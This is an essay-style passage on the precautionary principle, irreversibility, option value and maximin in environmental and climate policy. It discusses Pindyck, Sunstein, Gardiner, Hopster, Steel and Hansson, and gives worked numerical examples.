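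*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A policy to reduce pollution has sunk costs, such as smoke-cleaning equipment at power stations, which are a reason to wait until the danger is clearer. But preventing lasting damage brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it may favour adopting a policy too early or too late.

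For a given uncertainty and sunk cost, the amount of damage that becomes permanent while the government waits for evidence decides between them. Suppose a pollutant has a 40% chance of causing damage of 100, and equipment that would prevent the damage has an unrecoverable cost of 30. Installing it now has an expected net value of 40 − 30, or 10. Waiting a year would reveal whether the pollutant is harmful, so the government would buy the equipment only if it was needed. If 10 of the damage happened during that year, waiting would be worth 0.4 × (90 − 30), or 24, and would be the better choice. If 60 of the damage happened, waiting would be worth only 4, and the government should install the equipment now. The two options are equal when 45 of the damage happens during the year.

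Pindyck's model deals with a harder case, in which society keeps learning but never removes the uncertainty about the future. A pollutant builds up and slowly decays, and the cost of each unit of it to society varies at random. In the simplest version, an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve a policy to end emissions when that cost reached a certain threshold. Once uncertainty is included, society should wait until the cost reaches the threshold multiplied by

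γ / (γ − 1),

where γ is a number greater than 1 that gets smaller as the cost becomes more volatile. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the cost and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the threshold doubles.

The pollutant's persistence has the opposite effect. At the same discount rate, the threshold for a pollutant that never decays is half the threshold for one that decays at 4% a year. In this case, the effects of volatility and permanence exactly cancel out. Someone who considered only the uncertainty about the future, or only the permanence of the pollution, would get the timing wrong.

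In a simulation of climate policy by the economist Charles Kolstad, which Fisher describes, the sunk cost of equipment mattered but the permanence of emissions did not, because society could make up for investing too little early on by investing somewhat more later. Fisher and Urvashi Narain instead assumed that the probability of a catastrophe rises with the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. In their model, the sunk cost of equipment was no longer a clear reason to invest less at the start, because early investment also made the catastrophe less likely. Their assumption seems more realistic for dangers such as the collapse of an ice sheet, which extra spending afterwards could not undo.

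Posner argues that modest cuts in emissions would give us the option to slow or stop global warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein calls the argument important but says it leaves out the irreversible losses that come with the cuts, including sunk costs and any lasting harm from nuclear power stations that replace coal.

The Pew Center (2002), an American climate policy organisation, compared the risk of irreversible environmental damage with "the lesser risk" of unnecessary investment in reducing emissions. That ranking is plausible for climate change, but it depends on the size of the losses, not on only one of them being irreversible. Sunstein concluded in 2008 that the irreversible losses from climate change justified greater irreversible investment in cutting emissions.

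He also considers an argument for delay that has little to do with sunk costs. Future generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may be better able to deal with a problem. The economist Thomas Schelling objected to making relatively poor people today pay for the problems of richer people in the future. Expensive precautions could also leave those future people with less money to repair the damage. The argument for delay is weaker for losses such as the extinction of a species, which later wealth may not be able to reverse.

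As with the catastrophic-harm principle, it matters who bears the burden of precaution. For example, some of the risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, but its benefits are likely to be greatest in poor countries, which would lose the most if governments restricted it to preserve flexibility.

### Sierra Club v. Marsh

The examples so far assume that people will use an option sensibly if they still have it. Judge Stephen Breyer doubted this in *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, a 1989 US federal appeals court case. It concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead but does not require them to follow the study's conclusions.

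Some appeals courts had presumed that any failure to do an adequate study caused irreparable harm, so they were ready to halt projects on that ground. In the 1980s, the Supreme Court rejected such a presumption in environmental cases and told courts to weigh the harms on both sides. The appeals courts had already recognised that halting an activity could damage the environment. For instance, closing a logging road might stop workers from removing diseased trees and let an infection spread through national forests.

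Breyer argued that stopping a project over a missing study can prevent harm, even if the agency could complete the study and go ahead anyway. He identified the harm as the added risk to the environment when officials decide without the information. A later study may not remove that risk, because administrators are less likely to abandon a nearly completed project than one that has just begun. He attributed this partly to a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built".

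Sunk costs can produce the same result even when officials reason well. If a road would cost 100 and the study shows that it is worth only 80, the government should not start it. But if the government has already spent 60 when the study arrives, finishing the road costs only another 40 and yields 80, so it makes sense to continue. The study came too late to prevent the mistake, even though the government could still legally stop.

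Sunstein sees two possible grounds for Breyer's argument. One is the special value of the pristine area, which might be lost forever. The other is option value, since a court order that preserves the status quo keeps the choice open until the information is available. He thinks such an order is appropriate when the environmental risk is serious and the delay is not too costly, but not every time an agency violates the act.

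The argument extends the idea of irreversibility to decisions that people could reverse in principle but probably will not. A step may cause little harm itself and still deserve caution because it makes the next step hard to refuse. This could apply to AI development if an early investment made a later release hard to stop. But the claim needs evidence in each case, because almost any project becomes somewhat harder to stop once it has begun.

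Flexibility is not always worth preserving. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to make a bad choice when he heard the Sirens. Sunstein uses the story to explain "precommitment value", the value of giving up a choice in advance. Regulators who expect to give in to lobbying or short-term thinking might do better with a firm rule than with flexibility. However, a firm rule can also commit them to a precaution that turns out to be harmful.

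### When irreversible harm is also catastrophic

Sunstein combines his two principles by using the first meaning of irreversibility, a grave and lasting loss. In that sense, the irreversible-harm principle "is really part of" the catastrophic-harm principle, or at least of a principle for significant harm. The combined principle calls for special precautions against a catastrophe, and for stronger ones if the catastrophe would be irreversible. The earlier qualifications about costs and side effects still apply.

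Irreversibility in the second sense raises a separate question about timing, and the two principles can conflict. Suppose the harm in the earlier example were 1,000 instead of 100, nobody knew its probability, and the year of study would miss the danger in one harmful project out of 100. The irreversible-harm principle favours waiting, because the study would probably reveal the danger, for a loss of only 1. But if the study missed the danger, the developer would go ahead and suffer a net loss of 991, so maximin requires abandoning the project at once.

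Sunstein's cost test may support maximin here, since abandoning the project gives up at most 9 to rule out a loss of 991. But on expected value, waiting is better than abandoning it unless the probability of harm is above about 48%. The two rules give different answers because the study might fail. If the study were perfect, waiting and abandoning would have the same worst outcome, 0, and waiting would be the obvious choice because it could still produce a gain.

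The principles can also conflict when nobody expects to learn more about a danger. Option value then gives no reason to wait, but the catastrophic-harm principle may still justify a precaution. If the precaution has a large sunk cost, option value may be a reason to postpone it, while the catastrophic-harm principle is a reason to take it now. Sunstein admits that he has no formula for applying the irreversible-harm principle, and combining it with the catastrophic-harm principle does not provide one.

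A regulator can avoid some of these conflicts by looking for a cheap, reversible precaution that keeps the catastrophe preventable. A temporary halt to logging does this for the redwoods. Holding back a model's weights might also do this, because a developer can publish them later but cannot recall them once they are published. If no such precaution exists, or if the catastrophe could happen before anyone learns enough to prevent it, the regulator has to decide whether removing the worst case is worth the full cost of doing so.

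## Gardiner's core principle and its three conditions

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of climate change, argued that people should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, when three conditions hold: they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee them, and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept. He added that the threat must be realistic. Gardiner called this rule the core principle and placed it between weak and strong precaution.

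The core principle applies only when all its conditions hold. If a society faces a realistic catastrophe of unknown probability but would lose a great deal by preventing it, the principle does not apply, and the society has to decide in some other way.

### What Gardiner took from Rawls

The three conditions come from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) describes this as a choice between a society governed by Rawls's principles of justice and a utilitarian one. The worst position would still be acceptable under Rawls's principles but could be intolerable in the utilitarian society. Since nobody can say how likely they are to end up in the worst position, Rawls thought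 the only rational choice was the society governed by his principles.

Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a poor rule, and each of his conditions addresses one of its faults. Maximin ignores probabilities and gains, which matters little if people have no probabilities to work with and hardly care about the gains. The requirement that the rejected outcomes be intolerable excludes cases like Sunstein's choice between −5 and −6, where maximin would decide based on a trivial difference.

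Steigleder and colleagues list a further feature of Rawls's choice that Gardiner did not make a separate condition: nobody can revise the choice later. This matters because people who can change their minds may be able to try the riskier option and abandon it at the first sign of trouble, unless that first sign is the catastrophe itself.

The lack of probabilities is only one reason to focus on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk-avoidance. Ambiguity aversion is the idea that people without sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes, which is possible even with exact probabilities. Gardiner's first condition ties the core principle to ambiguity, so the principle no longer applies once someone produces trustworthy probabilities.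 Anyone who still wanted to give a catastrophe extra weight would then need a different argument, such as Sunstein's premium.

### The application to climate change

Gardiner treated climate change as a "paradigmatic application" of his principle. The philosopher Henry Shue later made a similar argument in *Mitigation Gambles* (2018), which Steigleder and colleagues examine in detail. Shue compares an ambitious policy, which would quickly bring net greenhouse gas emissions to zero, with an unambitious one. The table shows how the conditions carry over from Rawls.

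| Condition | Rawls's choice of a society | Shue's choice of a climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable probabilities | Nobody knows what position they will occupy | Nobody knows how likely a delay is to cause a catastrophe |
| Little concern for further gains | The guaranteed minimum is acceptable | People today can bear the costs of the ambitious policy |
| Intolerable outcomes | The worst position in a utilitarian society | The end of civilisation, or of humanity |
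| Realistic threat | Part of the thought experiment | Scientific evidence that warming could cause such a disaster |

The second row leaves out an important difference. Rawls's choosers protect themselves, but people who pay to cut emissions now are mostly protecting others who will live later. They might care a great deal about the money and very little about those future people, in which case the condition on gains would fail for selfish reasons. Shue therefore argues on moral grounds that if people today can prevent a catastrophe at an acceptable cost, refusing to do so exploits future generations for the benefit of the present one. His version requires that the cost be acceptable for the people who bear it, whether or not they want to pay.

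### Telling a realistic threat from a fanciful one

Without the requirement of realism, the paralysis objection would return, because anyone could imagine a catastrophe that the precaution itself might cause.

Gardiner wrote that the outcomes must be "in some appropriate sense 'realistic'". But Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, points out a tension between this requirement and the lack of probabilities. Calling an outcome realistic requires some evidence for it, and that evidence would support at least a rough probability. Without such evidence, nobody could tell realistic threats from fanciful ones.

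Hopster's solution is to apply the first condition to unreliable probabilities as well as missing ones. Gardiner's wording allows this, since it covers people who "either lack, or have reason to sharply discount" information about probabilities. In one of Hopster's invented examples, scientists estimate a 1% to 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable. The core principle could still apply if the scientists had little confidence in that range. Read this way, the principle covers some cases of bounded uncertainty.

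Someone can also judge whether a threat is realistic without assigning it a numerical probability. Hopster suggests asking whether researchers understand the mechanism that would cause the harm, whether independent lines of evidence support it, and how much qualified experts agree. It also helps to know whether anything similar has happened before and whether the system is prone to surprises. In his view, the fear that 5G networks will cause serious illness fails this test because it has no credible scientific basis.

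Many defenders of precaution add that a larger possible catastrophe requires less evidence to justify precaution. Critics reply that if this were always true, a large enough imaginary disaster would require almost none. Hopster avoids this by requiring a threat, however terrible, to meet the minimum standard of realism before its size can reduce the further evidence needed. He applies this to proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Opponents must first show good grounds for taking the feared harm seriously, and then limited evidence could be enough to hold the technology back.

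These criteria separate clear cases, but they can conflict. A new technology might have a well-understood way of causing harm but no historical precedent, and Hopster does not explain how much weight each criterion should have. Other philosophers have complained that precautionary principles depend too heavily on where the boundary of realism lies. Hopster rightly answers that a vague boundary can still have obvious cases on either side, but near the boundary, a little new evidence could change the advice from no special precaution to maximin. The condition on gains limits the damage, because a society that wrongly classifies a fanciful threat as realistic will give up little that it cares about.

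### Doubts about the estimate

Another way to exclude fanciful threats is to ignore any whose probability is below some very low threshold. Risk professionals call this the *de minimis* principle, after the legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced the idea to risk regulation in the 1980s, because many substances can cause cancer in principle but are extremely unlikely to do so in the amounts people consume.

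Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, argue that a low risk estimate is not enough if it may be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance will give someone cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that they are right. A regulator who multiplies the two figures gets one in 100 billion, so the less anyone trusts the estimate, the safer the substance appears. Carter and Peterson call this "clearly the wrong conclusion", since the true risk could be much higher.

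They also reject setting separate limits for the risk and for confidence in the estimate. A regulator using such limits might ignore one risk but not a much smaller one, merely because confidence in the estimate of the smaller risk was slightly below the limit.

Hopster replies that multiplication works if we fix the outcome as the realistic worst case. For example, the best evidence might suggest that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century. Doubts about that evidence are a reason to consider a larger rise, perhaps two metres. But once scientists have settled on two metres as the realistic worst case, weak evidence for a two-metre rise makes that rise less credible.

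This deals with doubts about how bad an outcome could be. In the cancer example, however, the outcome is fixed and the doubts are about its probability. The mistake there is simpler, because one in 100 billion covers only the 1% of cases in which the scientists are right. The regulator must add the risk from the other 99%. If the risk in those cases averaged one in 10,000, the total would also be about one in 10,000, roughly 100,000 times the original estimate. Hopster mentions a similar argument by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg that the chance that an analysis is wrong can be far larger than the risk it estimates.

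Doubts about a reassuring estimate make a threat harder to dismiss, but the threat becomes easier to dismiss if the doubts are about the only evidence for it. This does not produce an exact threshold, because calculating one requires an estimate of the risk if the scientists are wrong, and under uncertainty nobody has a reliable estimate.

Carter and Peterson raise another problem with letting the required evidence depend on the size of the harm, which is that people disagree about how serious a harm is. An environmental regulator considers the extinction of a salmon species in Alaska severe, but a company that wants to build there does not. If a harm counted as severe whenever one person thought it was, the standard of evidence would nearly always be too low. Averaging everyone's judgements does not work either, because a developer has an interest in playing down the damage and a regulator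 has an interest in preventing it, whatever its actual size.

The problem is smaller for a principle limited to catastrophes. In *A Climate of Risk* (2017), Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, who earlier wrote with Turner as Lauren Hartzell, defined catastrophes as "outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely". Developers and regulators would rarely disagree that such outcomes are serious. They might still disagree about a large loss of species, or a five-metre rise in sea level over a thousand years, and Hopster thinks only ethical debate can decide whether such harms count.

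### The triviality objection

Sunstein objects that the condition on gains makes the core principle trivial. If people care little about what they would give up by taking a precaution, they should obviously remove a realistic threat of catastrophe. But governments argue about precautions mainly because precautions require large sacrifices. Gardiner's condition excludes many of the cases in which Sunstein thinks maximin is problematic.

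The formula for Sunstein's cost test shows that maximin adds little when the sacrifice is tiny. If a precaution gives up 0.01 units in the good case and saves 1,000 in the bad case, expected value favors it whenever the catastrophe is more likely than about one in 100,000. Maximin leads to a different choice only for less likely catastrophes, and the requirement of realism may exclude many of those.

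Gardiner's defenders can answer that "caring little" refers to how much a loss matters to people, not how much money is lost. If a country whose income grows by 2% a year spent 2% of its income on a precaution every year, it would reach any given level of income about one year later. The same share of world income is more than $2 trillion a year, yet people who expect to be comfortable either way might reasonably regard a year's delay as a small sacrifice. On this reading, the core principle could justify some very expensive precautions. But this reply works only if the cost falls on comfortable people, since people already short of food or fuel would care about it a great deal.

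Hopster offers a different defence. Cost-benefit analysts who face a catastrophe of unknown probability must invent a precise figure, go without a definite answer, or leave the catastrophe out. He argues that a precautionary principle is useful because it keeps such outcomes under consideration and directs attention to the disputed judgements about harm and evidence. Even an obvious rule can be useful if it corrects a common mistake, and Sunstein defends weak precaution similarly.

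Other defenders relax the condition on gains. Steigleder and colleagues describe a family of catastrophe principles, including the one Hartzell-Nichols developed from Shue's earlier work. Broadly, these forbid people to risk a realistic catastrophe under uncertainty if they can avoid it at relatively low cost. Such a principle is not trivial, because a cost that is low relative to a catastrophe can still be one that people would much rather avoid. But applying it requires judging which costs are low enough.

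### Whether the catastrophe principle fits climate change

Steigleder and colleagues argue that this judgement is far harder than defenders of the catastrophe principle suppose. They agree that climate change could be catastrophic but deny that anyone has a well-defined way of preventing it at an acceptable cost. They think the principle is attractive partly because it seems to let people avoid the difficult work of comparing risks.

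Much of their evidence concerns how deeply modern economies depend on fossil fuels. Making ammonia, plastics, steel and cement causes 31% of annual greenhouse gas emissions, compared with 27% for generating electricity. Fertiliser made from ammonia helps to feed much of the world. Cement production releases carbon dioxide through a chemical reaction as well as from burning fuel, so clean energy would not eliminate its emissions. Wind power generates about 1–2 watts per square metre and solar power about 5–20, while fossil fuels generate 500–10,000. This last comparison is evidence that the change would be difficult, but it doesn't show that the change would be unaffordable, because it measures the use of space.

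Their stronger argument is that preventing one catastrophe may contribute to another. A poor country cannot control how quickly rich countries reduce their emissions, so its safest protection against a hotter climate may be to develop its economy as fast as possible, and coal may be the cheapest fuel for doing so. That could be a responsible policy for one government, but it would be catastrophic if every poor country adopted it. If the world instead cut emissions so fast that billions of people remained in poverty, those people would not find the costs acceptable.

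They also doubt that people know as little about the dangers as the argument requires. If the East Antarctic ice sheet took several hundred years to melt, societies might have time to adapt, especially if they had become richer in the meantime. A rise in sea level of several metres this century could leave them too little time. Someone who treated both as catastrophes of unknown probability would ignore useful information about timing.

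None of this refutes the core principle, which does not apply when its conditions fail. But it is a serious problem for the claim that climate change is a paradigm case, and limiting the principle to cheaper measures does not easily solve it. Maximin recommends a measure only if it improves the worst outcome. A modest cut in emissions might make a catastrophe much less likely, but if the catastrophe remained a realistic possibility, the worst outcome would be unchanged. Shue himself recognises that policies on emissions are a matter of degree. If only the most ambitious policy rules out the worst case, maximin supports only that policy, whose cost is the hardest to call small.

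The triviality objection therefore succeeds against a strict reading of the condition on gains, at least if the core principle is meant to guide policies that people actually dispute. A looser reading makes the principle useful in more cases, but someone then has to compare what would be lost by taking the precaution with the severity of the catastrophe, which is close to Sunstein's position.

### Whether precaution has a core

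*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases of precaution, including the environmental ones. It compares precaution to navigation, in which different practices suit different stages, from first facing a dilemma to resolving it. On this view, no single decision rule can capture precaution, and ranking precautionary principles from weak to strong makes little sense.

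A ship's captain, for instance, might post a lookout, slow down in fog, keep well clear of a reef and carry lifeboats. These are all precautions, but only some involve choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Posting a lookout helps the captain learn about danger in time to avoid it, which is closer to preserving option value. Keeping well clear of the reef provides a margin of safety, and the captain could do it even with an accurate chart and known odds.

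The objection is convincing if Gardiner's principle is meant to explain all or most precaution, but less convincing if the principle is a rule for one kind of decision. A captain can have many good reasons for caution and still benefit from a rule for the rare case in which one route might sink the ship, nobody knows the odds, and the safe route takes only a few hours longer.

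## Proportionality and consistency as tests of a precautionary principle

The captain's choice is easy only if the supposedly safe route is safe, and for all anyone knows, it might sink the ship too. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Neil Manson used this point to object to what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a precaution whenever it is merely possible that an activity will cause a catastrophe.

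Turner and Hartzell compare his objection to a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should become Christians because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. His critics answered that God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe only to protect themselves, so the wager would also forbid the belief it was supposed to require. Similarly, any precaution might eventually lead to a catastrophe. A carbon tax, for example, could cause a recession that brings an aggressive government to power, which then starts a nuclear war. A principle that requires the tax because catastrophe is merely possible without it would therefore also forbid the tax.

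Sunstein's paralysis objection relies on side effects that people have some reason to expect, such as more malaria after a ban on DDT. Manson's objection requires only side effects that someone can imagine, so it applies to every precaution, but it works only against a principle with the weakest possible knowledge condition, under which an imaginable harm is enough to justify precaution. *Complex Technology, Complex Calculations*, a paper on precautionary reasoning in law, even uses Pascal's wager to defend such reasoning in a limiting case. It concedes that people must still make difficult judgements about how bad each option is and whether the response is proportionate.

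A stricter knowledge condition rules out the nuclear war scenario but not the malaria one. Defenders of precaution therefore need a way to deal with a precaution's side effects when the evidence for them is as strong as for the original danger.

### Replies that Steel rejects

The philosopher Per Sandin proposes applying the principle only to the danger that is salient in a given context. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, the salient danger is infection, so the principle would not apply to the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel objects that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and significant harm. Sandin's proposal also seems to confirm Sunstein's complaint that people look at one risk at a time.

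Others argue that the duty not to cause harm matters more than the duty to do good, so a government should worry more about approving a dangerous chemical than about losing its benefits. But regulating is also an act, so if a regulation kills people, the government has violated its duty not to cause harm.

A third reply is that precautions should be proportionate, and that a ban is only one of many options. Steel thinks proportionality is the key to the problem but finds the usual wording too vague. Even a mild precaution can have side effects serious enough to trigger the principle again.

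### Steel's reconstruction

*Robust Decision Making and the Dilemma Objection to the Precautionary Principle* (Steel 2011) defends a reading of the principle meant to be neither trivial nor incoherent. The later book develops this reading in three parts.

Steel calls weak precaution the meta-precautionary principle. It rules out decision methods that can leave a regulator unable to decide under uncertainty, but the regulator cannot use it to choose between arsenic limits of 50, 10 and 5 parts per billion.

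The second part consists of Manson's three adjustable elements: the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy. A "version" of the principle specifies all three. One version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another would require replacing the activity with an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence of such harm.

Proportionality, the third part, limits which versions of the precautionary principle people can use and what they can justify with them. It requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

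According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a regulator looking for a suitable version of the precautionary principle first chooses a safety target and defines the harm condition as a failure to meet it. The regulator then chooses the least demanding knowledge condition that gives a consistent result. To check consistency, the regulator applies the same two conditions to the precaution's side effects as to the original danger. Finally, the regulator compares the costs of the measures that pass.

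A simplified model shows what the consistency test involves. Suppose people can rank all evidence on a single scale of strength. For harms that satisfy the harm condition, let *a* be the strength of the evidence that the activity could cause one, and *b* the strength of the evidence that the precaution could. A version with knowledge condition *k* requires the precaution, and does not forbid it, if

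*b* < *k* ≤ *a*.

No value of *k* meets this requirement unless *a* is greater than *b*. So the precaution passes only if, for harm of the same seriousness, the evidence against the activity is stronger than the evidence against the precaution.

In Manson's example, both dangers are bare possibilities, so *a* equals *b* and no version of the principle works. But if scientists understand how greenhouse gases could cause a catastrophe, while the nuclear war remains a bare possibility, a regulator can avoid the contradiction by requiring a plausible mechanism. The boundary between realistic and fanciful threats depends on how well supported the precaution's own dangers are, so the regulator does not need a universal one.

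Boyer's (2019) *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* reports that Steel also defines scientific uncertainty more broadly than Knight did. For Steel, it is the lack of a model that has proved reliable at the kind of prediction in question, and uncertainty in this sense is a matter of degree. The precautionary principle can therefore apply even when someone has calculated a probability using an untested model.

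### A carbon tax

According to Boyer, one version of the precautionary principle that Steel favours calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions qualify because the mechanism is scientifically plausible and many millions of people could suffer severely from climate change.

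A carbon tax passes under this version. Steel cites estimates that an effective tax would reduce the world's gross domestic product by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and sees little basis for calling that an economic catastrophe. At 2% annual growth, the world would reach the same output six months to two years later than it would without the tax.

An immediate worldwide ban on fossil fuels would probably fail the consistency test. Fertiliser production depends on these fuels, so there is a plausible mechanism by which the ban could cause famine. A regulator can reject the ban and accept a tax on fossil fuels without putting a price on anyone's life. Steel's version of the principle also avoids a difficulty with maximin, which supports cutting emissions only if doing so improves the worst outcome. It can justify a significant restriction even if some chance of catastrophe remains.

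Efficiency then favours the tax over, for example, technology rules that would reduce emissions by the same amount at twice the cost. But if cost were the only remaining test, a token tax would be better still, so this version of the principle has to exclude token measures by requiring a "significant" restriction. People who disagree about climate policy will also disagree about what is significant.

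The word "catastrophe" raises a similar problem. In a review of Steel's book, Manson complained that Steel gives one clear catastrophe and one clear non-catastrophe but no definition, and no way to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. A loss of 3.5% of output may be easy to classify, but a 15% loss with mass unemployment would not be. The average also doesn't show who bears the loss, which matters if the tax keeps poor countries poor. The consistency test requires these comparisons because it applies the same harm condition to both the danger and the precaution.

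### Choosing between versions

Several versions of a precautionary principle may pass the consistency test and still support opposite measures. If the harm condition is serious damage to wildlife, a ban on DDT passes, because there is good evidence that spraying causes such damage and little evidence that a ban would. If the harm condition is a large number of human deaths, a ban fails in a country with widespread malaria, and a measure to keep DDT available could pass.

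Turner and Hartzell found the same problem in the Wingspread statement, which covers threats to "human health or the environment". They split it into one principle for health and another for the environment, and pointed out that a precaution required by one might cause the harm the other is meant to prevent. For instance, restricting genetically modified crops might protect the environment but make it harder to feed people. Someone would then have to decide which aim is more important.

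Efficiency is not enough to choose between measures, because the cheaper one may protect something less important. In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, Munthe (2015) argues more generally that innumerable ways of setting the harm and knowledge conditions lead to proportionate measures, and that these measures can differ radically in what he calls "the price of precaution". He thinks only an ethical theory can determine how high that price should be, and that Steel tries to do without one.

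Someone could therefore choose the conditions that give the conclusion they want. Steel's procedure makes this harder because, once the safety target is fixed, the evidence largely determines the knowledge condition. Boyer also mentions a theorem in the book's appendix about the uniqueness of suitable versions. But an opponent of DDT can still choose a safety target that concerns only wildlife.

A partial remedy is to set the target before considering any measures, and to include all harms of similar gravity, whoever suffers them. A complete ban on DDT would then fail the test in a malarial country, but ending its use on crops while keeping it for malaria control might pass. Someone must still judge which harms are similarly grave. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, found that maximin has the same limit, because precaution is possible only if people can compare the value of the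 outcomes well enough to identify the worst.

The way evidence is assessed can also allow manipulation. Steel thinks regulatory scientists may legitimately let concern for health affect how much evidence they require. Toxicologists, for example, usually divide the dose that appears acceptable in animals by 100 before setting a limit for humans. In his review of Steel's book, Manson objected that the same harm would then be counted two or three times. With a genetically modified crop, scientists would apply a precautionary standard of evidence, the government would tell regulators to decide by a precautionary principle, and the regulators would choose a version designed for that crop.

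The objection is strongest when scientists relax their standards for the technology but not for the precaution. In the model above, this raises *a* and leaves *b* unchanged, so the precaution may pass only because of the uneven standards. Regulators can reduce the problem by using the same standard for both dangers and reporting any margin of safety separately from the best estimate.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel leans towards precaution because he believes governments have repeatedly responded too late to environmental dangers, while harmful overreactions are rare. One alleged overreaction was a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. He argues that this imbalance arises when an influential party stands to gain soon from a decision and the harm is uncertain or distant.

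Boyer points out that this record supports a narrower principle than the one Steel defends. The record covers government policy on plausible mechanisms of catastrophic harm to health and the environment, but Steel also discusses preemptive war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. AI is partly outside the record too, although environmental policy is not the only area where influential parties stand to gain in the short term. The history is a good reason to correct a habit of delay, but it does not determine how large the correction should be.

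### When no version passes

The precautionary principle cannot justify a measure that no version of it can consistently recommend. Steel illustrates this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Supporters of the war feared that Iraq had weapons that could cause a catastrophe. But a large war can also cause a catastrophe, by well-understood means. Any knowledge condition loose enough to include the suspected weapons would also include the dangers of the war.

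Steel claims that consistency eliminates versions of the principle that ban everything. Munthe replies that consistency tests a precautionary measure rather than a version of the principle. He argues that a version forbidding every option is inert, like the rule "do not needlessly torture unicorns", and that the test doesn't show it to be false. He would add a separate requirement that a plausible principle must not systematically forbid all options. Munthe seems right about the logic, but the practical difference is small because Steel's procedure would pass over the inert version anyway.

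When a precautionary measure fails the test, that does not make the original activity acceptable. The measure may only have been too drastic, and a milder one could still pass. In Iraq, weapons inspections would have carried much less danger than an invasion.

Precautions against new technologies have the most trouble passing the consistency test, because the dangers are often conjectural while everyone understands what a restriction would cost. Limiting the harm condition to catastrophe makes the test easier to pass, since few precautions could plausibly cause a catastrophe. This is a strong reason to prefer a narrowed principle, but it also allows very expensive precautions. Suppose a loss of 10% of national income would be a catastrophe, and the only effective precaution costs 9%. That precaution passes the consistency test, and it is also the most efficient measure because there is no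 alternative. Steel's two tests therefore set no limit on costs short of catastrophe, whereas Sunstein holds that even the cheapest way of removing a danger may be too expensive.

### Hansson's limits of precaution

Hansson examined maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and concluded that people must apply it to the precaution as well as the danger. His example, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how this can reverse the expected advice. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, but scientists disagree about whether the treatment would work. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. The example assigns this harm a value of −5 and the death of the lake a value of −12.

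| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Someone thinking only of the lake would call the treatment a precaution. Maximin favours doing nothing, because treatment could lead to the worst outcome, a dead lake and harmed animals. Hansson accepts doing nothing as the precautionary choice. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the maximum regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Expected value favours treatment if its chance of saving the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%.

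The treatment would also pass Steel's consistency test if the harm condition were a loss as serious as the death of the lake, since the treatment itself causes a loss of only 5. Maximin compares complete outcomes, including losses that the precaution fails to prevent, while the consistency test considers only the harm that the precaution causes. That seems better if the treatment has a fair chance of working, but the treatment would still pass if that chance were one in a thousand.

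A regulator could also require precautions to be effective. However, Turner and Hartzell point out that people must understand the causes of a danger to know which precautions are most effective, and the precautionary principle is meant for cases where those causes are not understood.

Hansson's other main warning is that when people divide up decisions, "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness." Sandin's surgeon example shows how this could happen. For one patient, the worst outcome without antibiotics is a fatal infection, so maximin favours prescribing them. If every surgeon reasons this way, bacteria may become resistant and infections untreatable, which is worse than the outcome each surgeon was trying to avoid.

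Steel replies that any decision rule can give different answers when people divide a problem differently. But maximin is particularly vulnerable to this. A surgeon who calculates expected values can count each prescription's small contribution to resistance. Under maximin, that contribution matters only if a single prescription changes the worst outcome, which it almost never does.

The consistency test has the same weakness as Sunstein's cost test, because precautions that pass individually may be ruinous together. Regulators have to test the whole set, so they need to know what other regulators are planning.

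### Proportionality and consistency in European law

The European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000) set out how EU institutions should apply the principle. It uses some of the same words as Steel, but their meanings only partly overlap.

| Requirement | Commission | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure fits the level of protection that regulators have chosen | The measure fits the plausibility and severity of the threat |
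| Consistency | The measure is similar to what regulators do in comparable cases | The version that supports the measure does not also oppose it |
| Costs | Regulators examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting | Regulators prefer the cheapest measure that passes the consistency test |
| Review | Regulators revisit the measure as scientific evidence improves | No separate requirement |

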